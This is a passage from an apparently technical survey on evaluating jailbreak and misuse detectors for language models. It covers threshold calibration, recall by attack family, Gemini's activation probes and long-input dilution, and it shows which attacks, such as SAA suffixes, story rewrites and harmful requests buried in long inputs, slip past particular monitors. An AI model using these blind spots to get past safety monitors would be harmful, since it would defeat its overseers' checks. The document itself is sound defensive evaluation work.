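That figure is an average over all the sets of 200 prompts a team might have drawn. Any one set will give a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the resulting rate as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which means a standard deviation of about 1.5 points here. The exact distribution gives these ranges:

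| Calibration prompts | Budget | Threshold | Long-run false-positive rate in 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10th-highest score | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50th-highest score | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 200 | 1% | 2nd-highest score | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10th-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |

With 200 prompts and a 1% budget, two unusual prompts determine the threshold. Measuring the rate on a finite test set adds more noise, and with 500 test prompts the standard deviation in the first row rises to about 1.8 points. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore treated a measured rate of up to about 9% as compatible with a 5% budget.

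### Too many false alarms on real prompts

They set each threshold to allow a false-positive rate of up to 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of everyday questions and instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
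| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Sixteen of the 20 rates were above 9%, and most were still too high to be explained by chance after correcting for 20 comparisons. MTK's rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, so the threshold worked on the kind of prompt used to set it. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 rates exceeded 5%. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak phrases made little difference.

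The false-positive rates are high partly because MTK's reference bank and the probe's training data also contain Dolly prompts. The Dolly prompts used to set the threshold resemble these and get low scores, which lowers the threshold. But the perplexity baseline has no reference data, and its false-positive rate was still at least 12.2%. Real messages presumably contain more pasted text, typing errors and odd formatting than Dolly prompts do. The small size of the calibration set doesn't explain the high rates, because thresholds set on equally few ToxicChat prompts gave MTK a lower false-positive rate.

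When traffic is heavy, even a false-positive rate slightly above target adds many false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes an email filter with a 1% false-positive rate, which sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day. At 1.5%, it would send them 750. With the same volume of harmless traffic, a 5% limit would allow 2,500 false alarms a day, but MTK's false-positive rate on Mistral would produce 13,600.

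Other detectors have exceeded their false-positive limits by similar margins. *SALLIE*, a 2026 paper on detecting attacks in text and images, reports that one version of its detector flagged 6% of harmless texts although its validation limit was 0.1%. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies during calibration. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. For the first model, the threshold also caught only 1 of the 19 cases it should have caught, down from 11 before it was raised.

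A threshold can also be too high for new data. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in Deepset and applied them to documents containing indirect injections. Three dedicated detectors flagged 2.7%, 14.5% and 39.7% of the harmless documents, while a general language model acting as a judge flagged only 0.1%. But the judge missed 80.5% of the injections that tried to change the target model's behaviour, such as by making it answer in another language. Its AUC on these injections was 0.909, so a lower threshold might have caught many more while still flagging no more than 1% of the harmless documents.

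Calibrating on the right mix of prompts still controls only the overall false-positive rate. If a tenth of harmless prompts contain pasted code, a detector that flags 41% of those and 1% of the rest meets a 5% limit but is nearly unusable for programmers. A team can set a separate threshold for each group if it can identify the groups from the input. If it knows how common each group is in real use, it can also weight the calibration prompts to match. Neither method helps with kinds of prompts missing from the calibration data.

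### What recalibration reveals

Tehabsim and colleagues next set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. MTK's false-positive rates on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the budget. Its mean recall across the twelve families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Of the 42 prompts in the nanoGCG family on Llama-2, MTK caught 39 with the Dolly threshold and 18 with the ToxicChat threshold.

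Much of MTK's apparent recall therefore depended on a threshold that would have flagged about a quarter of real users' harmless prompts on Llama-2. After recalibration, MTK barely detected some families. Each cell gives MTK's AUC, then its recall at the recalibrated 5% threshold.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
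| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |

The 500 prompts behind the SAA figures all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. Recall was similar, at 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3, 99.9% on Mistral and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffixes, recall rose to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so on those two models the suffix makes MTK miss most of the attacks. On Vicuna, recall was still only 6.7% without the suffixes.

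The recall a team loses depends on which harmless prompts it calibrates on. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi recalibrated five guard models on paraphrases of harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench that were written to sound dangerous. At their default thresholds, the guards had flagged 5–92% of such paraphrases. Recalibration narrowed that range to 11–23%, but recall on JailbreakBench fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. If a product's users rarely write such prompts, a threshold this strict lowers recall for little benefit.

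### How AUC can be high when recall is near zero

On Llama-3, MTK's AUC for SAA was 0.918, yet it caught one SAA prompt in 500. To see how this can happen, suppose there are 100 harmless prompts and every attack scores higher than 92 of them but lower than the other eight. A random attack then outscores a random harmless prompt 92% of the time, so the AUC is 0.92. If at most 5% of harmless prompts may be flagged, the threshold has to be above every attack's score, and recall is zero. Raising that limit to 8% lets the threshold drop below the attacks' scores, which brings recall to 100%.

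AUC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. A detector that catches nothing at false-positive rates below 5% can therefore still have an AUC of 0.95, and one that catches nothing below 1% can have an AUC of 0.99.

Real scores can bunch together almost as tightly as in the example. On Llama-2, recall on SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6% (from 27 to 38 of 500 harmless prompts). A team that calibrated on 200 prompts could, by chance, set its threshold on either side of that jump. If attack and harmless scores had followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.918 would have meant a recall of about 63% at a 5% false-positive rate.

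A low recall can also come from poor ranking, which no threshold can fix. HiddenDetect's AUC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so it scored most of these attacks below most harmless prompts. Reporting AUC next to recall helps distinguish poor ranking from a poorly placed threshold. In 11 of the 16 combinations of four internal detectors and four models, at least one attack family with 50 or more prompts had an AUC of at least 0.85 but a recall below 20%. With SAA excluded, this was still true of nine combinations, and Zulu was one of the missed families in eight of them.

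### A 1% budget

Many products could not tolerate flagging one harmless message in 20. When the limit was 1% of harmless messages, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% recall across the twelve families. The comparison between MTK and the linear probe also changed at that limit.

| Model | MTK: AUC | MTK: recall at 1% | MTK: recall at 5% | Probe: AUC | Probe: recall at 1% | Probe: recall at 5% |
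|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 16.0% | 60.8% | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 36.9% | 55.4% | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK has the better AUC and the better recall at a 5% false-positive rate, but the probe has much higher recall at 1%. A team that needs a 1% rate would therefore pick the wrong detector if it chose by AUC or by recall at 5%. MTK's advantage on Vicuna is less certain, because its measured false-positive rate there was 2.0% instead of the intended 1%, while the probe's was 1.2%.

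The perplexity baseline averaged at most 17.1% recall at this budget, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. Running it alongside an internal detector would cover SAA prompts that the detector misses. The two detectors' false alarms can add up, so a team might have to limit each to 0.5% to stay within 1% overall.

### Adding one attack family to the reference data

When a detector misses an attack family, an obvious response is to give it examples of that family. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts from the original source. After each change, they refitted the detector and reset the threshold to a 5% budget. Each cell gives recall on SAA, followed by mean recall on the other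 eleven families, averaged over three reference banks.

| Change to the references | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary prompts | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-style prompts | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while mean recall on the other families fell by 5.8 points. The control barely changed either figure, so the SAA-style prompts caused both changes. Vicuna's results were similar. On Llama-2, recall on the other families was no lower than in the control. On Mistral, recall fell on every family, including SAA.

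The bank stayed the same size, so adding SAA-style prompts meant removing 200 ordinary ones. The experiment can't show whether the addition or the removal hurt performance on the other families. A team that enlarged the bank instead might see a smaller drop on those families.

If the team working with Llama-3 had retested only on SAA, it would have seen a complete success and missed the loss of recall on other families. It would also have missed the loss if it had checked only the average recall over all twelve families, which rose from about 72% to 75%. To notice it, the team would have had to compare the other families' recall before and after the change, at the same false-positive rate.

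Trained classifiers can have the same problem. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that updating a shared guard model for a new threat can make it worse at detecting existing ones, and proposes training a separate model for each threat. But in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), Ming, Chen and colleagues updated a company's guard model for six new threats in turn and report that it kept its general screening ability. Each update used about 4,000 generated examples, half of them harmless. For new categories of harm, the harmless examples were on the same topic as the harmful ones, so the model couldn't succeed by flagging the topic.

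MTK is also sensitive to the random choice of its references. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference bank at random from the same sources and kept the test prompts fixed, recall on SAA with Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3% over 50 seeds. The 100% in the earlier table comes from the random seed in MTK's public release. By mean AUC, that seed ranked first on three of the four models and second on the other, so results from the released version are probably near the best the method can achieve.

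### Recall for each family at a stated false-positive rate

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each attack family at a fixed, low false-positive rate, along with the false-positive rate measured on harmless prompts like those expected in use. For MTK on Llama-3, such a report would show that a threshold set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts flagged 3.2% of 500 other ToxicChat prompts, 95.6% of AutoDAN prompts and 0.2% of SAA prompts. A reader given only the mean AUC of 0.962 could not tell that this threshold missed nearly all SAA prompts.

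The report should also give the number of prompts in each family. Three of the twelve families are versions of one method, PAP, which rewrites requests to be more persuasive. They have only 19, 44 and 37 prompts, yet they account for a quarter of every average. In the smallest family, MTK with Llama-3 caught 13 of 19 prompts, which is compatible with a true recall from about 46% to 85%.

The percentages may not hold for other systems. The four language models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may produce activations that are easier or harder to classify. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe to three of the models and used an adapted version of HiddenDetect, so their results for those two are weaker evidence of how the original methods perform. An automatic process labeled WildChat's prompts as harmless, so some of the false alarms there could be real attacks. ToxicChat and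 WildChat represent real traffic in general, so a bank or a hospital would need harmless prompts from its own users.

All the attacks were public, and nobody had adjusted them to evade these detectors. When Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks against HiddenDetect, its recall fell to nearly zero, so recall against a determined attacker could be much lower than the figures here. But a missed prompt does not always lead to harm. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 model answers that an automatic judge had marked harmful, and only three contained harmful details that someone could act on.

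## Google's tests of misuse probes for Gemini

A company that builds its own detector can list in advance how users' inputs will differ from its training data, then build a test set for each difference. Google DeepMind did this for activation probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber attacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). One simple probe missed 13.7% of short requests but 99.1% of requests placed inside very long inputs.

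### Nine test sets, two of them used for validation

The researchers trained the probes on one group of data, made choices about them using a second (the validation data), and measured errors on a third (the test data).

| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harmless prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
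| Harmless long inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long inputs containing an attack | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks in published jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one group. The everyday training prompts include traffic from one Google product, while the validation and test prompts include traffic from another. The test prompts are all about coding, which the validation prompts exclude.

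The researchers trained every probe design 100 times from different random starting weights, then used the validation data to choose which version to keep and to set its threshold. If the validation and test data had come from the same source, the threshold would have suited the test data unusually well. The test could then have missed the kind of problem that Tehabsim and colleagues found when they applied thresholds set on other data to real users' prompts.

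If the validation data has no long inputs, a team can't use it to tell which version of a probe handles them best. For one design, the version chosen on validation data had a test error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 versions had 1.8%. The 3.5% figure is the fairer estimate, because a team can't choose a version by its results on future inputs.

The harmless security questions resemble attacks. For example, one asks how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The multi-turn attacks start innocently and become malicious, and the harmless conversations develop similarly but never become malicious.

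The researchers made the long inputs by surrounding short requests with public code on related subjects. The harmless inputs average more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks from the test because they contained requests that were also in the training data.

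For the jailbreak set, Google applied published methods, such as adding text to a request, to the short test attacks. Of the nine test sets, this is the closest to a new dataset of a known attack type, because the probes were trained on similar requests without the added text. For the last set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a story. To check that the story was still harmful, an automatic judge compared the answers it produced with an answer to the original request.

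### No design was best on every test

The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received written instructions for classifying prompts. The averaging probe scores every token and takes the mean. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight in the mean. The selected probe, which Kramár and colleagues used in their further experiments, takes a weighted mean of every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. The single-token probe adds up the highest token score from each of 20 sets of learned weights. The first four rows show false-positive rates, and the next five show the share of attacks missed.

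| Test set | Averaging | Attention | Selected | Single-token | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 24.6% | 19.7% |
| Harmless long inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
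| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 8.7% |
| Stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Weighted test error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 4.50% | 2.04% |

Kramár and colleagues tested 16 classifiers, and none was best on every set. One missed only 2.7% of the multi-turn attacks, 0.8% of the jailbreaks and 3.9% of the stories, but it flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs and 70% of the harmless security conversations.

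The selected probe missed 8.6% of the short attacks but only 2.4% of the jailbreaks made from them. The jailbreak methods are supposed to make attacks harder to detect, so the probe may be responding partly to the text they add. The test sets contain no harmless requests altered by the same methods, so the results can't show how often the probe would flag those. A team repeating this test should include some, which would also show whether the low miss rate is likely to carry over to jailbreaks with different added text.

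The stories were much harder to detect. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, almost as many as the averaging probe, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth. Good results on published jailbreaks therefore poorly predicted how these probes would handle the same requests disguised in a new way.

Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The percentages imply a set of only 61 harmless security conversations, of which the selected probe flagged seven and the averaging probe flagged five. Seven out of 61 is compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 6% to 22%. The long-attack results fit a test set of 231 inputs, although the paper's appendix gives larger counts. If there were 231, the averaging probe missed 229 and the selected probe missed seven, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

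### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any input with a mean above 0. In a 40-token request, the mean is

(20 × 5 + 20 × (−1)) / 40 = 2

The probe flags the request. If the same passage is in a 10,000-token input, the mean is

(20 × 5 + 9,980 × (−1)) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99

The passage hasn't changed, but the harmless tokens now outweigh it, so the probe doesn't flag the input. A probe that takes the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens scores both inputs 5.

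Even with learned weights, a few harmful tokens can have little effect on the score of a long input. If each of the 20 harmful tokens had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they would account for only 2% of the total weight in an input of 900,000 tokens. This probably explains why the attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks. The probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs, although the paper says at one point that this kind of weighting causes too many false alarms on long inputs.

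Taking a maximum has its own cost, because every extra window is another chance for a false alarm. If each of N independent windows has a probability q of causing one, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a million, the chance is 0.003% for 31 windows and about 59% for 900,000. Real windows overlap, so the figures would differ, but the risk still grows with length.

The averaging probe's results show this trade-off. Kramár and colleagues also tested a version that is trained in the same way but classifies inputs by the highest value of a moving average that favours recent tokens. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but flagged 13.6% of the harmless long inputs and 75.4% of the harmless security conversations. The selected probe, which also has a small neural network and learned weights, flagged only 1.2% of the harmless long inputs.

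Training an attention probe on long examples also worked. The probe missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long inputs, but training cost 22 times as much. A team that tests only on data from the same source as its training data might never notice the problem. On a set of public classification tasks built that way, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any other design.

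The long attacks are artificial, and each contains its harmful request in a short, self-contained passage, which suits a method that looks for one high-scoring window. In a real attack, the harmful purpose might be clear only from several files read together. The selected probe could still catch it, because a token's activations also reflect the text before it, but these tests don't measure how often it would.

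### Guard models can miss long attacks too

Guard models can miss short harmful passages in long inputs, even though they read the whole input with a full language model. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, on short harmful or harmless texts placed inside Wikipedia passages. Total lengths ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. Average recall fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest, while the share of harmless inputs classified correctly hardly changed.

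The drop could come from the length itself or from the shrinking share of harmful text. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues filled other inputs entirely with copies of a harmful text. Recall still fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, but this was only about a third of the original drop. The smaller share of harmful text therefore seems to be the main cause, though the estimate is approximate because repeated text is unusual. In another test, they hid everything except the harmful passage from six of the models, and recall on long inputs rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

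Length affected some models much more than others. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's recall fell from 83.7% to 68.9%, while WildGuard's fell from 86.4% to 0.1%. About 40% of WildGuard's answers at the longest length were unreadable, and the researchers counted those as errors. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not miss a larger share of long attacks than of short ones, but the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4% of the long attacks and 11.4% of the short ones.

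Splitting a long input into chunks and flagging the whole input if any chunk looks harmful restored much of the lost recall. At 32,768 words, using 256-word chunks raised the average F1 of six guards from 40.2% to 78.1%, but it also raised their false-positive rate from about 16% to 45.4%. F1 still improved because 58% of the test inputs were harmful. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, flagging nearly half of the harmless long documents would make the method useless without a further check.

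Ordinary documents might cause even more false alarms, because Chen and colleagues had removed from their filler any Wikipedia passage that at least one of a group of guard models flagged. Each extra chunk of unfiltered text would probably add more risk of a false alarm than a filtered one.

### How a good average can hide a missed attack set

Kramár and colleagues combined the nine error rates into one number. They gave false alarms on everyday prompts and long inputs a weight of 50, because most users are harmless and should almost never see their prompts flagged. False alarms on security questions and conversations have a weight of 2, and missed attacks have a weight of 5. The published results match this formula:

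test error = (50 × A + 2 × B + 5 × C) / 57

A is the mean false-positive rate on the everyday prompts and long inputs, B is the mean false-positive rate on the two harmless security sets, and C is the mean miss rate on the five attack sets.

| | Attention probe | Single-token probe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15% | 3.47% |
| B | 6.68% | 17.00% |
| C | 35.91% | 9.86% |
| Test error | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The attention probe ranks higher even though it misses 87.9% of the long attacks and the single-token probe misses none. Most of the single-token probe's error comes from flagging 6.5% of the harmless long inputs.

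Missing every attack in one set adds only 100/57, or about 1.75 points, to the test error. Flagging 4% of the harmless long inputs adds the same amount. A company could reasonably accept that trade-off if the five kinds of attack stayed equally common, but an attacker who discovers that long inputs get through can send every attack as a long input. The attention probe would then miss 87.9% of that attacker's attacks, compared with its average of 35.9%.

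Reporting the result on the worst attack set alongside the average would show the problem. On the worst set, the attention probe misses 87.9% of attacks, the selected probe 42.5%, the single-token probe 22.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20.7%. The single-token probe still has too many false alarms for many uses, so neither the average nor the worst case is enough to choose a design.

The weights also affect the thresholds, because Kramár and colleagues set each threshold to minimise the same kind of weighted error on the validation data. In an earlier version of the study, missed attacks had a weight of 1, and an attention probe had a lower test error (0.94%) than Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.32%) even though it missed 92.2% of the long attacks. The researchers raised the weight to 5 after seeing how many attacks the probes missed. A team should agree on its weights before seeing the test results, and check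 whether reasonable changes to them alter the ranking.

### What a planned list can miss

The researchers designed the new probes after learning that long inputs were a problem, so the long-input test shows that they fixed a known weakness, but it gives less evidence about weaknesses they hadn't identified. They also chose the selected probe after seeing the test results, which may slightly inflate its figures. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs, found another of the leading designs. Its search used some long inputs as feedback, so long inputs were not entirely new to that design.

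The ranking of the best probes is uncertain. When the researchers simulated repeating the training and selection, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time. The simulation covered only the variation between training runs, so a different choice of test sets could change the ranking further. All nine test sets concern cyber attacks, which can look very similar to legitimate security work, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of misuse.

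Data that the developer didn't design can reveal other changes. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that the company Reflection AI built for its own model. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, then kept it unchanged for datasets from elsewhere. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 5.73% of 750 harmless security requests, about ten times the rate. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the company's main test set and 78.7% of the harmful requests in a public benchmark.

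Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on recordings of successful attacks by Gray Swan, a security company. Before monitoring, 8.27% of the attack attempts had succeeded, but only 0.56% succeeded without the probe flagging them. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this doesn't show how well the probe would detect someone trying to evade it. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

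### Probes in the public versions of Gemini

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of cyber-misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They don't say which design or threshold Google adopted, or what happens when a probe flags a prompt. They also don't give detection or false-alarm rates from the deployed system.

Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model. In the version they tested, the probe passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower test error than using either classifier alone. They also report that a combination costing roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone. But the error bars overlap, and the researchers chose the best combination by comparing many thresholds on the test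 data, so the gain on new prompts could be smaller.

A threshold that works for the probe alone may be wrong when the probe is combined with Flash. Flash can resolve some of the uncertain cases, but it doesn't check attacks that the probe confidently passes. A team would therefore need to test the combined system on each kind of attack, including long inputs, and count how many never reach Flash.

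Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers safeguards that operate while the model is in use. For cyber misuse, it evaluates coverage and resistance to attack separately.

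## Measuring detection on samples of real traffic

Kramár and colleagues chose which kinds of input to test and how many of each to include, whereas users determine both in a random sample of real traffic. If every message has the same chance of selection, the share of harmful messages estimates prevalence, the share of flagged messages that are harmful estimates precision, and each attack type appears about as often as people use it. A curated dataset can't provide these figures because its makers set the proportions. However, annotators working on a random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless messages.

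### One day on Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. They removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English, 240,000 in total. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. Offensive tweets contain insults or swearing but don't attack anyone for belonging to a group.

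On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones. Political groups were the target of 66% of the hate in German, while 41% of the hate in India was religious.

The researchers then ran public hate-speech classifiers, including Google's Perspective, on these samples and on existing academic datasets. They measured average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With the tweets ranked from highest score to lowest, it is the mean of the precisions calculated down to each hateful tweet. If the only hateful tweets are at ranks 1 and 4, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 75%. The table shows the best classifier on each of six samples.

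| Sample | Hateful tweets | Average precision, academic data | Average precision, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 65.7% | 30.9% |
| German | 1.0% | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| English | 0.4% | 52.9% or 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 31.6% | 9.1% |

The paper gives two different academic figures for English. In the first four rows, academic scores are within four points of each other, but scores on random tweets range from 11% to 43%. One Indonesian classifier's score fell from 90.2% on academic data to 3.5% on random tweets. Across all classifiers and samples, average precision was 40% on academic data and 9.4% on random tweets.

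### How much of the drop comes from low prevalence

Some of this drop occurs because average precision falls when hateful tweets are rarer, and academic datasets usually contain a much larger share of hate than Twitter does. In the example with hateful tweets at ranks 1 and 4, suppose each harmless tweet were replaced by ten with the same score. The second hateful tweet would move to rank 22, and average precision would fall from 75% to about 55%, although the classifier would still rank hateful tweets above harmless ones as often as before. Tonneau and colleagues don't separate this effect from the others. A team could do so by weighting the harmless posts in the academic data to match the real prevalence, then recalculating average precision.

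Prevalence can't explain all the differences in scores, however. About 0.3% of tweets were hateful in both the Nigerian and the Indonesian samples, yet the best classifier for Nigeria scored 30.9% and the best for Indonesia scored 11.1%. Perspective scored only 8.6% on the Nigerian tweets. The best classifier for Nigeria had an advantage, because the HateDay annotators' guidelines drew partly on the definition the classifier's developers had used.

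The errors suggest two other causes. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, so the classifiers often confused rudeness with hate. This confusion matters more on Twitter than in a dataset with equal numbers of offensive and hateful tweets. The targets of hate also differed from those in the training data. Two-thirds of the samples had a larger share of political hate than academic datasets did, and the classifiers missed it disproportionately often. Average precision correlated with how closely the targets in academic datasets matched those on Twitter (0.76), but not significantly with the amount of academic data. With only 12 samples, this evidence is suggestive.

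Whatever the cause, the scores on random tweets are the ones that matter for moderation. The share of all tweets that moderators would have to read is

share to review = recall × prevalence / precision

Moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English, that is 5.1 million tweets a day. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, they would read about 18 tweets for each hateful one they caught. Reading only 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most samples.

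### Training on the past and testing on the future

HateDay covers a single day, so it can't show whether a classifier gets worse as users and attackers change. A time-ordered split can. It works like this:

1. Sort the messages by date and choose a cut-off.
2. Train the classifier and set its threshold using only messages from before the cut-off.
3. Score the later messages without changing anything.
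4. Report recall and the false-positive rate for each later month.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on the next nine months. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end.

Only the prompts from WildChat are real user interactions, although the paper describes all its data that way. They include all 19,650 harmless prompts and a few of the jailbreaks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated using 76 prompt templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, choosing each by one of two rules with equal probability. One rule selected templates in proportion to their votes, to imitate novices, and the other in proportion to how fast their votes were rising, to imitate people who follow the latest attacks. Most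 of the remaining jailbreaks come from online forums. The researchers added harmful requests from other datasets to nearly all the jailbreaks.

The rise in missed attacks therefore depends on how well website votes track what attackers do. Successful jailbreaks that attackers keep private would not appear in the data. The dataset also can't measure precision in real use, because about 17% of its prompts are jailbreaks. Among the WildChat prompts that had drawn toxic answers from a model, the researchers found only 54 jailbreaks, or about 0.3% of the WildChat prompts. Recall on those 54 would be a small but useful check. They come from the same source as the harmless prompts, so a detector can't catch them just by recognising the style of a jailbreak website.

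### Why a random split would hide the decline

With 3,000 prompts from 76 templates, each template appears about 39 times on average. If a team randomly assigned 80% of the prompts to training, about 31 copies of a typical template would be in the training set and eight in the test set. The detector would then be tested on December's jailbreaks after training on others made from the same templates. In a time-ordered split, a template that first appeared in June can't be in February's training data. Piet and colleagues didn't run a random split, so we don't know how much the results would differ.

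A time-ordered test still mixes old and new attacks, because people keep using old templates. Suppose 80% of a later month's jailbreaks use templates from the training month. An overall recall of 94.5% could then mean 94.5% on both groups, or 99% on old templates and 76.5% on new ones. To distinguish these cases, a team can record when each template first appeared and report recall separately for templates from before and after the cut-off. The published results don't include this breakdown.

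In a retraining experiment, the researchers used the current detector each week to label that week's prompts, then trained a new detector on all the labels so far. They compared this with retraining on correct human labels and with not retraining.

| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
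| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Training the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector correctly labelled nearly all of the next week's jailbreaks. With only a week of initial training data, the detector that used its own labels had a recall of 97.3% at a 0.3% false-positive rate, compared with 99.8% for the one that used human labels.

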